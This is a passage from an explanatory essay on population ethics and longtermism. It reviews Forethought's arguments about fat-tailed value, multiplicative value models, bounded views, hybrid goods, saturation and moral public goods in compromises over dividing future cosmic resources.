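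The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. If each step down the list halved the intensity, seven steps would cover more than a hundredfold range. The researchers also simulated people who each remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The simulated answers matched the real ones better when the intensities came from a lognormal distribution, which has a heavy upper tail, than when they came from a bell curve.

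This is weak evidence. The sample is small, respondents had to turn old memories into ratios, and the simulations compared only two distributions. Most respondents also gave larger ratios than their own ratings implied (ratings of 10 and 8 imply a ratio of 1.25). This was true of 88 per cent of respondents for pleasure and 86 per cent for pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think that people run out of room at the top of the scale, but exaggeration would produce the same pattern, and the survey had no questions to detect it. But some of their choices worked against their hypothesis. They asked for the ratings first, which may have encouraged modest ratios, and they excluded several answers that described dramatic differences from the main analysis. The Qualia Research Institute, where Gómez-Emilsson works, paid for the survey.

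The two researchers also discuss reasons to expect a narrower range. Hearing responds roughly to the logarithm of a sound's intensity, and feelings might be similar. Sensations use energy, so evolution had little reason to make them stronger than behaviour requires. Neither point sets a definite limit, and neither would apply to minds designed for intense experience. Even a flawless survey would leave a gap in the argument, because it would measure how intense experiences are, not how much value a unit of resources can produce. A very intense experience might need a much larger brain.

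MacAskill and Moorhouse think the argument survives such doubts, because anyone who is unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should expect a fat-tailed one on average. Whether this holds depends on how the possible cases are averaged. Suppose a rival's project is equally likely to be half as good as the best use of the same resources or a thousandth as good. The average of the two fractions is about 0.25, which is not negligible. But if the project is worth 1 unit in either case, the best use is worth 2 units in the first case and 1,000 in the second. That is 501 units on average, so the project is worth only 1/501 as much. Someone with a linear view who cares about absolute amounts should use 1/501, because nearly all the value at stake is in the case where the project is far worse than the best use.

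Another reason to expect s to be low doesn't depend on measuring intensity. People who disagree about what wellbeing is can still agree about how to improve it today, because health and money help with nearly everything. Forethought expects this agreement to break down as technology lets people aim more precisely at their own idea of wellbeing. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which would be worth little to someone who thinks wellbeing is the satisfaction of desires. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles.

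The disagreement can persist even between people who share a moral theory. Two classical utilitarians who want to fill the universe with happiness still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently. If there are no objective moral facts, Forethought thinks they are extremely unlikely to settle on the same answer. If there are such facts, agreement is more likely, although people may not be motivated to act on what they discover.

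So there could be many more rival linear views than well-known moral theories. But if two utilitarians each think the other's favourite experience is 90 per cent as good as their own, s is 0.9 and both lose very little. Having many rival views is a problem only in combination with fat tails, which would make even an experience close to someone's favourite nearly worthless to them.

### Value as a product of factors

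MacAskill and Moorhouse list mistakes that a rich, free and peaceful civilisation might make without anyone noticing. It might have too few people, or too many people with mediocre lives. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them votes and so hand them control of everything. It might tolerate too much suffering for the sake of autonomy, ban the most valuable activities as unnatural, or fill space with identical copies of one excellent life when variety matters. People disagree about which of these would really be mistakes, so no choice is safe on every reasonable view.

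To explain how a single flaw could do so much damage, they suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors:

v = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Each factor lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the future does in one respect, such as happiness, freedom or diversity. In one of the paper's examples, the six factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. The paper compares this to the life of someone who has good health, close friends and plenty of money but suffers from severe depression.

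In their toy model, a future's score is the product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, so each added factor halves the average score. With five factors, the average score is about 0.03, three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48. The usual scale divides these scores by the score of the best feasible future, taken here as the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64. On that scale, the average future is worth about 0.05, and about six in a thousand futures are mostly-great.

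These figures describe futures in which nobody aims at the best outcome. The parties to a compromise do aim at what they value, and fall short only where they have to concede something. But the losses from their concessions also compound. If a group starts from its ideal society and concedes 20 per cent on each of five factors, it keeps 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of that society's value.

| Conceded on each factor | Retained with 1 factor | Retained with 5 factors | Retained with 10 factors |
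|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 10 per cent | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 20 per cent | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

With five factors, concessions can reduce each by only about 2 per cent if the future is to be near-best, and by about 13 per cent if it is to be mostly-great.

Two groups with linear views would therefore often do better living apart than sharing one society. If they divide the galaxies equally and each arranges its own half perfectly, each keeps half of the possible value, by its own view. A shared society is better for both only if neither has to concede more than about 13 per cent on each of the five factors.

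Trading one issue for another also helps less when value is a product. In Ord's example, Victoria the vegetarian and Paul the donor could each give way on something they cared little about, because the good done for animals and the good done for the poor added up. But one group might decide how society treats digital minds while the other decides how large the population should be. Then a group that gets only 0.05 on the issue it gave up can't retain more than 0.05 overall, even if it gets its way on everything else.

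The product model has several weaknesses, which bias its results in different directions. One is that no factor can be negative, so no future in the model is worse than extinction. But a civilisation that spread enormous suffering through space could well be worse than an empty universe. If one of the five factors could take any value from −1 to 1 with equal probability, half of all futures would be worse than extinction, and the average would be 0. Letting every factor go below zero would not fix the model, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number, so a future with two terrible flaws would count as good. A better model would subtract harms separately, which would make the outlook worse than in the original figures.

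The outlook would be better if the factors were correlated. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also choose a sensible population size. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same value, the average product rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and about 13 per cent of futures are mostly-great. Conceding 20 per cent on every factor still leaves a product of 0.33, whether or not the factors are correlated. But correlation may mean that groups have fewer separate things to concede. For example, two groups that agree about whether anything matters besides conscious experience may also agree on several other questions.

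It is also unclear how often value is a product of its factors. Multiplication makes sense for some pairs. For example, if nobody is conscious, variety hardly matters. It is less convincing for others, and many people would say that a happy society with too much inequality has lost some of its value but not most of it. If value were the average of the five factors, conceding 20 per cent on each would leave 0.8. MacAskill and Moorhouse present the formula as a toy model, and 0.33 illustrates what it implies rather than estimating the actual value.

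### Hybrid goods and the limit on what they add

Groups with linear views can do better than 1/n if they find a hybrid good that serves several of their views at once. In Forethought's example, some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom. If they create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, both groups may get nearly everything they want from the same resources. Their views are then resource-compatible, even if the best use of resources under one view is almost worthless under the other.

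Suppose n equal groups find a hybrid good that achieves a fraction h of each view's maximum. If they devote all their resources to it, each group gets h of its maximum, compared with 1/n under an even split. The hybrid good is better when h is greater than 1/n, and it multiplies what each group gets by nh. Since h is at most 1, the gain is at most n-fold. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* illustrates the limit with two people who each own a galaxy. One values pleasure and the other freedom, and each agrees to adjust their own society to suit the other. Even if both galaxies achieve 99.999 per cent of their potential on both views, trade has only doubled what each person gets. A hundredfold gain would require a single good that was nearly optimal for 100 value systems, and Forethought doubts that one would usually exist. It expects more from moral public goods, which many people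 value at least a little for moral reasons.

With two groups, nearly doubling the value each gets from an even split is enough to raise it from 0.5 to almost 1. With more groups, a large gain can still leave a large loss. If 100 groups find a hybrid good with an h of 0.05, each gets five times as much value as under an even split but still loses 0.95. If groups devote everything to the hybrid good, the future is mostly-great for them only when h is above 0.5, however many groups there are.

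Hybrid goods can also help groups of unequal size. Suppose one group has 90 per cent of resources, another has 10 per cent, and h is 0.8. The larger group would lose if all resources went to the hybrid good, since it would retain 0.8 instead of 0.9. But the two could devote 40 per cent of all resources to it and leave the other 60 per cent to the larger group. The larger group would then retain 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 instead of 0.9, and the smaller one would retain 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 instead of 0.1, so the smaller group would get most of the benefit.

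The size of h depends on how many more resources it takes to satisfy both views together than to satisfy one alone. If a mind that is both blissful and wise takes twice the resources of a mind that is only one or the other, h is 0.5, and two equal groups would do just as well to divide their resources. If it takes only a quarter more, h is 0.8. The compromise over wild animals in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, which gave ecologists and animal welfarists each 60 per cent of the value of complete victory, is a hybrid good with an h of 0.6, only a fifth better for each side than an even chance of winning everything.

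Fat tails make a high h harder to find. Suppose that, out of a million possible uses of resources, only ten achieve more than half of the maximum value on the first view, and only ten do on the second. If the two rankings are unrelated, the expected number of uses in both groups is 10 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in ten thousand. If half of all uses achieved more than half of the maximum on each view, about 250,000 would do so on both. Forethought expects little from trade between linear views for essentially this reason. When the best use of resources on each view is very specific, a compromise is unlikely to achieve much more than the groups would by using their resources separately.

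Annie and Bob, who worship different gods, can't easily find a hybrid good, because no act of worship can be directed to both gods. Annie and the environmentalist Claudia could perhaps agree on temples surrounded by forest. Forethought calls this pattern, in which similar views gain less from compromise, a "narcissism of small differences".

But a smaller gain from trade does not always mean a worse result. Suppose Annie and Bob each have half of the resources, and Annie thinks worship of the wrong god is 60 per cent as good as worship of the right one. She retains 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 without any trade. If she shared the resources with Claudia instead, and neither saw any value in the other's favourite projects, Annie would do better only if they had a hybrid good with an h above 0.8. If Annie thinks worship of the wrong god is worthless or sinful, however, her similarity to Bob doesn't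 help her.

The calculation with a million uses may be too pessimistic, because it assumed that the two rankings were unrelated. Most moral views have developed among people with similar needs and emotions, and many value conscious beings whose lives go well. A mind that is good at producing pleasure may also be good at understanding things or forming friendships. If five of the ten best uses on one view were also among the ten best on the other, the two groups could choose from five hybrid goods, any of which would give both a mostly-great future.

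As noted earlier, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a future full of blissful machines might lose almost everything of value for people who also care about knowledge and friendship. A hybrid future of blissful and wise beings could still be good on both views, since machines are only one way to produce bliss. But a hedonist would have to accept somewhat less bliss per unit of resources, and nobody knows whether wisdom would reduce the bliss by 5 per cent or 95 per cent. Forethought considers resource-compatibility between linear views unlikely, but it does not estimate h for any actual pair of them.

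## Whether diminishing returns make near-best futures cheap

In an even split, groups with linear views lose most of what they value because each of them can always use more. A group whose view has steeply diminishing returns may lose almost nothing, because it soon has little left to gain from further resources.

A simple bounded curve shows how little such a group might need. Measure resources in star systems, and let the value of x star systems, as a fraction of the upper limit, be

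v(x) = x/(x + K)

where K is the number of star systems that brings value halfway to the limit. If a common-sense utopia around one star is worth exactly half of the limit, K is 1. Nine star systems then reach 0.9, and 99 reach 0.99. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of stars humanity could affect at about 10²². If a trillion groups divided them equally, each would have ten billion stars and would lose about one ten-billionth of the achievable value.

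Such a group could also use its resources badly without losing much value. If a compromise produced only a hundredth as much value per star as the best use would, the group would need 900 star systems instead of nine, which is still almost nothing. So on a bounded view, a poor hybrid good matters little. But scale can't make up for every flaw. If value is a product of factors and one of them is freedom, a society without freedom gains little by spreading to more stars.

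### Reasons to think that value levels off

The main reason to expect value to reach its limit early is the intuition that common-sense utopia is already nearly as good as things can get. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1, anyone who values this utopia below 0.5 must prefer a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to a guaranteed utopia. Forethought concedes that this is hard to accept.

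MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a psychological explanation for the intuition. People tend to feel that their lives would be almost perfect if they could get some one thing, and when they get it, their expectations rise. A society that reached common-sense utopia might likewise discover how much better things could be. This is a good reason to doubt our judgements about the quality of life in a utopia, but a weaker reason to doubt that one solar system is big enough. A different reason to doubt the latter is that people may be bad at responding to large numbers. In surveys, the amount people say they would pay for charitable programmes often hardly changes with the number of people helped.

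A formal argument also supports an upper limit on value. Without one, there could be a gamble with a 1/2 chance of a future worth 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. No mixture of this gamble and extinction is exactly as good as an ordinary good future, because any chance of the gamble, however small, has infinite expected value. This violates continuity, one of the conditions that the scale of value depends on. Another reason for a limit is the conflict, mentioned in the previous section, between linear views and common sense over tiny chances of vast value.

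These last two arguments support a limit on value, but they don't show that it is low. A limit a million times higher than anything humanity could achieve would avoid the infinite gamble as well as a low one would. Only the intuition about common-sense utopia suggests value levels off within a few star systems.

### When a bounded view is linear in practice

Any small enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. If everything humanity could do falls within a small stretch of the curve relating resources to value, doubling the resources almost exactly doubles the value, even though the curve eventually levels off.

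MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is true of the most natural kind of bounded view, which sets a limit on the value of the universe as a whole. The observable universe is probably a tiny part of everything that exists, and other civilisations may already have created an enormous amount of value elsewhere. Let B be that amount, measured in star systems of flourishing, and let R be the number of star systems humanity could use. A group with a share r of them, when the rest is neither good nor bad on its view, raises the total from B to B + rR. With the curve above, the retained fraction works out as

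V(r) = r(1 + m)/(r + m), where m = (B + K)/R

| m | Retained with a 1 per cent share | Retained with a 10 per cent share | Retained with a 50 per cent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If other civilisations have created 100 times as much value as humanity ever could, m is at least 100, and a 10 per cent share retains about 10 per cent of the value, however small K is. The argument requires a curve that never becomes completely flat. If value stopped rising at some point and the rest of the universe had already reached it, nothing humanity did would matter, and there would be no loss to measure.

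Work in population ethics gives this argument more general support. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) examines views on which the value of a population is not simply a sum over its members, such as average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare. In one example, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise it to 2 or create any number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. Average utilitarians prefer to raise it no matter how many people we could create, because the average would stay below 1.5 if we created them.

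The answer can change if there are many other people whom the choice doesn't affect. Add 10¹⁵ people elsewhere with a welfare of 1. Helping the original ten billion now raises the overall average by about 0.00001, while creating a trillion new people raises it by about 0.0005, or 50 times as much. In general, adding n people with welfare w to a background population of size Z and average welfare c changes the average by

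n(w − c)/(Z + n)

Adding n lives with average welfare w to a background population of Z lives with average welfare c changes the overall average by almost exactly n(w − c)/Z when Z is much larger than n. This change is proportional to n, so average utilitarians have to judge new lives as if each contributed its welfare minus a fixed critical level, c. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the same holds for variable value views, on which extra lives count for less and less as the population grows. A large background population therefore makes these views linear too, but it complicates compromise because good lives count as a loss if their welfare is below the background average. Other groups could make the future worse, according to these views, by filling their galaxies with such lives.

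Not every view behaves this way. An average utilitarian who counts only future people can ignore everyone who has already lived. Tarsney and Thomas also discuss a view that ranks people from worst off to best off and reduces the weight of each successive rank by a constant factor. With a large background population, that view gives almost absolute priority to those who are worse off, rather than becoming a sum.

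The size of the background population is the weakest part of the argument. Tarsney and Thomas make a strong case that it greatly exceeds the present human population, since it includes past animals. But to make a view linear over the whole range of a compromise, the background population has to be large compared with everything humanity could create in 10²² star systems. That requires a great many aliens, and Tarsney and Thomas claim only that a background population of this size is plausible.

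### Bounding humanity's contribution

Setting the limit on the difference humanity makes, rather than on the value of the whole universe, avoids the problem of distant aliens. B then drops out of the formula, and m is K/R. If the limit is high enough that K is 100 times what humanity could use, the view is still linear in practice. If K is one star system, m is 10⁻²², and nearly everyone can have a near-best future.

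MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to adopt a high limit, because it gives up the intuition that motivated the limit. But there is a wide middle range where a view gives up that intuition and still implies that little value is lost when a hundred groups compromise. When m is 0.001, for example, common-sense utopia is worth only about 10⁻¹⁹, yet a 1 per cent share still retains 0.91 of the value.

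A more basic objection is that views about the difference one makes can conflict with the goal of making the world better. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show this with a coin toss. The numbers are the total value of the world:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A gives equal chances of 10 and 20 units of value. Option B gives equal chances of 10 and slightly more than 20. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. This means B *stochastically dominates* A, and anyone who only wants the world to be good should choose B.

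Someone who is averse to risk in the difference they make may choose A, because compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B adds either nothing or 20 + x. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that limiting how much a difference can be worth has the same effect. If a difference of d is worth d/(d + 10), A is worth 0.5. B has a 50% chance of making a difference worth less than 1 and otherwise makes none, so it is worth less than 0.5 however large x is. A person with this view would turn down an arbitrarily large improvement to the world because half the time it would come from luck rather than from them.

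Agents who reason like this can also do worse as a group. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, two donors each choose between a safe programme and a risky one. The safe programme saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of the two programmes will succeed. Each donor may prefer the safe programme, although two risky ones would certainly save four lives without the harm. Human groups would avoid this outcome if they all cared about the difference humanity makes as a whole, but it could still arise between two civilisations.

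This is a serious problem for an impartial theory of what makes the world better, but less serious for people who care especially about humanity, or about their own descendants, and don't claim to be impartial. They can apply the limit to how well the lives they care about go, whoever is responsible. Good lives on distant planets don't count in their ranking, so they can prefer A without contradicting themselves. They must then be indifferent to what happens to anyone else, which many people would find worse than violating stochastic dominance. But someone with a partial view can still take part in a bargain, and would be easy to satisfy.

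### Adding up goods and bads

A low limit makes it cheap to produce enough good. Whether it also makes a near-best future cheap depends on how the view treats bad things, such as lives full of suffering. Let g be the amount of good in the future and b the amount of bad, in units that would cancel out on a linear view. Extend the curve to negative amounts by making it symmetrical, so that v(−x) = −v(x). There are two ways to combine goods and bads:

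- **Separate aggregation:** V = v(g) + v(−b)
- **Joint aggregation:** V = v(g − b)

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two futures, one with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, the other with 5 units of good and no bad. With K = 1, the mixed future is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, under separate aggregation and 9/10 under joint aggregation. The purely good future is worth 5/6, or about 0.83, under both. The mixed future is therefore better under joint aggregation but worse under separate aggregation. The rankings differ because the extra five units of good add little once value has begun to level off, while the first unit of bad counts almost in full under separate aggregation.

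The same effect becomes extreme when civilisation fills 10²² stars. Suppose common-sense utopia around one star is worth at least half of the upper limit, so v(1) is at least 0.5. By symmetry, one star system that is as bad as the utopia is good contributes −0.5 or less. All the other star systems together can contribute at most 1. The total therefore can't exceed 0.5, and the future is not mostly-great even though only one in 10²² star systems is bad. The same share of the world's present wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

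The fewer resources it takes to reach the limit on value, the more damage a single bad star system does. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 instead of 0.5, one bad system leaves a value of at most 0.2. If there is no limit on how bad things can get, so that each bad system subtracts 1, one cancels all the good in the universe, and two make the future worse than extinction.

For people with such a view, the loss from a compromise depends much less on their share than on what others do with theirs. A group with a millionth of the stars would have 10¹⁶ of them and could get almost all the good it wants. But if the other groups create nine star systems' worth of suffering, perhaps some of it as a threat, the group retains only 0.1. For it to retain 0.9, the suffering must stay below about a ninth of one star system's worth.

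Diminishing returns do give this group something to offer. It could keep 99 star systems, which bring it 99 per cent of the way to the upper limit on goods, and give the rest to others in return for preventing suffering. It would lose very little by this, so its bargaining position is much better than it would be under a linear view. But it still has to find a way to check 10²² stars for a tiny amount of suffering.

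The result of one part in 10²² also depends on two assumptions that someone could reject, one of which is that common-sense utopia is worth at least half. With m at 0.001, a group with a 1 per cent share still retains about 0.82 when one part in ten thousand of all resources goes to bads. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that raising the limit makes a view closer to linear, but at this level it is still far from linear for a group with a 1 per cent share.

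The other assumption, that the best feasible future contains no bads, may be false, because even the best realistic futures may contain some suffering. Suppose the best feasible future has nine bad star systems and therefore a value of 1 − 9/10 = 0.1 before rescaling. A future with 18 bad systems is worth about 0.053, or 53 per cent as much, so it counts as mostly-great. With the scale set this way, a mostly-great future can contain up to about twice the lowest realistic amount of bad things. If there is no limit on how bad things can get, even the best feasible future might be worse than extinction, and the scale would no longer make sense.

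It is not clear that value should have a lower limit. With separate aggregation and K = 1, a world with 999 bad star systems and nothing good has a value of −0.999, so any further amount of suffering can lower it by at most 0.001. Adding a hundredth of a star system of good raises it by about 0.01, so someone with this view would accept unlimited extra suffering for a small amount of good. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this totally wrong and conclude that separate aggregation without a lower limit is perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view. It is also the kind on which bads lower a future's value the most.

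### The tipping point under joint aggregation

Joint aggregation makes near-best futures much easier to reach, since enough good can always make up for some bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that it lets tiny changes in the balance of good and bad greatly change a future's value. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of suffering and just enough galaxies of flourishing to cancel it out is exactly as good as extinction. If one common-sense utopia around a single star would be near-best on its own, adding it makes the whole future near-best, although hardly anything in it has changed.

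The same tipping point appears when groups divide resources. In the previous section, a group with a share r retained r + (1 − r)s on a linear view, where s is the average value of what others do with a unit of resources. Under joint aggregation, the group applies the bounded curve to that total. With 10²² stars and K = 1, almost any total gives a value close to 1 if it is positive or −1 if it is negative. For a group with a tenth of the stars, the total changes sign when s is about −0.111. At s = −0.11 the future is near-best, and at s = −0.12 it is almost as far below extinction as the view allows.

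So these people lose almost nothing by compromising, as long as the balance of good and bad elsewhere isn't too negative. In that case a near-best future is easy to reach, even without removing all suffering. But the group's own small share doesn't guarantee this, because a share of one in a million offsets what others do only if s is above about −0.000001.

If bads have no lower limit, or a very low one, joint aggregation may also favour extinction. In an illustration from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000, so a 1 in 10,001 chance of it would cancel the value of an otherwise certain best feasible future. They allow an exception if aliens would settle our part of space after humanity died out and would be more likely to create something terrible.

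MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that only a narrow range of bounded views makes a mostly-great future easy to reach, and that those views are not very plausible. This conclusion is about kinds of moral theory and doesn't show that few people hold such views. Many people care mainly about their families, their communities and the places they know, and have never thought about how to add up goods and bads across galaxies. An objection that would persuade a philosopher to abandon a theory may not change these people's preferences.

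### Value that saturates with similar lives

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a population ethics draft by MacAskill that came out of joint work with Tarsney, offers another reason for value to level off, which doesn't depend on the intuition about common-sense utopia. It starts from the idea that variety is valuable in itself. Many people prefer a world where a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives to one where the same number of people are all exact copies of the happiest person in the first world.

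Standard theories imply that a world of copies of the happiest person is better than the varied world. Raising everyone in the varied world to the happiest person's level of welfare is better for almost everyone and worse for nobody, so it improves the world. Replacing all of these people with copies of the happiest person then leaves the level of welfare unchanged, so on most theories the resulting world is equally good. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by accepting the principles behind these two steps only when the variety of lives stays the same.

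MacAskill supports the intuition that variety is valuable in itself by imagining an extremely long life. Most people would prefer to fill it with many kinds of wonderful experience than to repeat the best one endlessly, even if they could never be bored. He adds that the first carving of Michelangelo's *David* seems to have had more value than any replica. A sceptic can answer that variety is only a means to learning and discovery, or a hedge for people who don't know what is valuable. MacAskill thinks the intuition holds despite this objection, but his argument rests mostly on imagined cases, and someone who doesn't share his reaction to them has little reason to accept the view.

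The theory places all possible kinds of experience on a map, with similar ones close together. Each good experience brightens its location and the area around it, but each additional similar experience adds less brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones. In a toy version with nine cells, a cell that receives x units of welfare has a brightness of x/(x + 1). Copies of one life can brighten at most six cells, so their value stays below 6 however many there are, while a varied world can approach 9. In this example, filling the universe with the single best life would retain at most two thirds of the achievable value.

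To see what this implies for compromise, ignore the overlap between cells. Suppose there are M kinds of experience, and each kind reaches half of its maximum value when there are k examples of it. If people spread x experiences evenly over all the kinds, the total value is

M × (x/M)/(x/M + k) = Mx/(x + kM)

This is the same bounded curve as before, with K equal to k times M. A small share of resources is enough only if humanity could create many more experiences than K. Forethought suggests that approaching the maximum might take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and gives an example in which each kind needs trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to reach the halfway point. Together these make K about 10⁶⁰. Haggstrom's figure of 10⁴⁵ happy beings for the Milky Way would mean about 2 × 10⁵⁵ in 20 billion galaxies. If whole lives are the unit, m is then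 about 50,000 and the view is linear in practice. If experiences are the unit and each being has a million of them, m is about 0.05, and a 10 per cent share of resources retains 0.70 of the value. These numbers are all guesses, but they show that saturation alone doesn't make a small share of resources enough for a near-best future.

The theory weakens the argument about distant aliens. That argument assumed a single total for the whole universe, so that value created anywhere reduces the value of adding more elsewhere. If each kind of experience saturates separately, alien lives reduce the value of human ones only if they are similar. In an infinite universe, however, every kind of experience may already have occurred somewhere, as MacAskill acknowledges. One could then say that further lives make no difference, or an infinitely small one.

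Other groups' projects are also worth more on this view than on most linear ones, because a group that devotes its galaxies to an unfamiliar kind of good life adds a kind that might otherwise never exist. But a compromise would lose much of the possible value if many groups independently settled on similar lives, or if nobody was interested in forms of life very unlike our own, even if everyone was happy.

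Bad experiences cause the same problem as before. By default, MacAskill treats them symmetrically with good ones, so suffering saturates too, and in a world that already contains enough of it, creating one barely good life can justify adding more. He considers such difficulties the strongest argument against the view. If suffering doesn't saturate, there is no limit on how bad things can get, and small risks of enormous suffering dominate every decision.

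*Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics for a future shared by humans and AI, reaches a bound in a different way. It divides the credit for anything people have in common equally among everyone who shares it. When M people with barely happy lives join a population of N, their contribution depends on the fraction M/(N + M), which can never exceed 1. That fraction is already 0.9 when the newcomers outnumber the original population by nine to one, so most of the gain from numbers comes early. Under the theory, the arrival of a vast number of such people also harms the existing community. People who accepted the theory would have little reason to want distant galaxies just to increase the population, and might object if others used them that way.

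### Whether utilitarians face diminishing returns

As noted in the previous section, even utilitarians might have diminishing returns if they used resources to seek infinite value or to trade with distant civilisations. Suppose there are ten ways to seek infinite value. Each takes a tenth of all resources and is half as likely to work as the one before, and the chances are small enough to add together. A utilitarian with 10 per cent of all resources can fund the most likely way and secure about half of the total chance of success. One with 30 per cent can fund the three most likely ways and secure about 88 per cent.

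Trade with distant civilisations would also have diminishing returns if a few partners were much more valuable than the rest. So would research into how to conduct such a trade, since the most useful discoveries would probably come early. But if a partner gave in proportion to what it received, a utilitarian with twice the resources could get twice as much from it, until the best partners had nothing more to offer. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave these possibilities open, and nobody has shown that any of the approaches would work.

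## Pooling resources for goods that every view values

People with different linear views compete for every galaxy, and a hybrid good that suits many of them is hard to find. But they may share a goal that none of them puts first. Someone who mainly wants to spread her own culture through space may also care a little about happy lives of any kind, and so may her rivals. Such lives would then be a *moral public good*, something that many people want for moral reasons, whoever provides it. Present-day examples are relieving poverty in distant countries and ending factory farming. If everyone contributes, each person gives up one share of resources and benefits from all the shares.

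Forethought illustrates this with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each of them can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. All their values are linear, and each person values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Without an agreement, everyone chooses simulations and gets 1 unit of value. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies that are worth a thousandth of a unit each:

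1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000

Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, whereas two owners who trade hybrid goods can at most double what they get.

The gain is enormous, but the remaining loss depends on what counts as part of a person's view. If the simulations count, her best future is one where she owns all million galaxies, which would be worth 1,000,000. Pooling then raises her retained fraction from a millionth to a thousandth, but she still loses 99.9 per cent. In general, if N people pool their resources for a good that is worth m times as much to each of them, per unit of resources, as a private project, the retained fraction rises from 1/N to m. The shared good is in effect a hybrid good with a very low h, and is worth funding only because so many people value it.

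If the simulations are instead just something she wants, and her moral view concerns only the shared good, pooling raises the fraction of value retained on that view from 0 to 1. Pooling can therefore nearly eliminate the loss when self-interest competes with a morality that everyone shares. It does much less when the private projects are themselves moral causes, as they would be for someone who thinks spreading her religion is the most important thing anyone can do.

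### From poor relief to distant galaxies

The economist Milton Friedman described this idea before it had its current name. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he observed that he benefited equally from the relief of poverty whether he or someone else paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to give "provided everyone else did", but not without that assurance. Social pressure can provide it in a small community but usually not in a large, impersonal one, and Friedman accepted that this justified government action to set a minimum standard of living. He saw no way to decide how high the minimum should be except by how much tax most people were willing to impose on themselves.

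Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, developed a formal theory of such transfers. In their simplest example, Mutt earns $10,000, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is better off when Jeff's income rises. Transferring some of Mutt's money to Jeff can then benefit both. Mutt would probably give it voluntarily if they were the only two people. In a large population, each rich person is tempted to leave the giving to others, and Hochman and Rodgers suggest that this temptation is the reason for having a government. People "choose to compel themselves" to give, as they do when they vote for taxes to fund other public goods.

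In another of their examples, five people earn $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, and each wants to transfer $100 to everyone who is poorer. The richest pays $400, the poorest receives $400, and the one in the middle pays and receives $200. These transfers can be justified without comparing one person's gain with another's loss, so the argument needs no common unit of value. But it assumes that everyone has the same tastes and that nobody can avoid paying. Hochman and Rodgers acknowledge that tastes differ, and that this raises the question of which level of government should redistribute income.

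The economist James Buchanan, whose colleagues at the University of Virginia developed the theory, became less sure of it. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems* (Kuehn 2022), he at first made an even broader case for redistribution, but by the mid-1970s he had largely rejected that approach and proposed narrower criteria.

The term "moral public good" comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Forethought points out that Christiano was arguing against David Friedman, who had overlooked the point made by his father, Milton. Forethought extends the idea to space. People will never visit most of the galaxies they allocate, so most of what they can get from those galaxies is moral or ideological satisfaction. A moral public good is also harder to fund than many ordinary public goods. Harbours could charge ships a fee to help pay for a lighthouse, but a person who wants a distant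 civilisation to exist benefits when it does, whether or not she helped pay for it.

### A model with ten billion people

Forethought's main model has ten billion people and a total wealth of $100 trillion. They can spend it on basics such as food and shelter, on private projects such as simulations of themselves or societies that follow their own culture, and on a shared good. Each person's utility is

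U = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what she spends on her own basics, y is what she spends on her private projects, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. A dollar for her private projects is worth five billion times as much to her as a dollar for the shared good.

A person spends each dollar where it adds the most utility. If x is the amount already spent on basics, one more dollar for basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls as x grows. One more dollar for private projects always adds 0.025. The two are equal when x is 400, so a single ruler who owned everything would spend $400 on basics and the rest on private projects. The shared good would get nothing, because a dollar spent on it adds only 5 × 10⁻¹².

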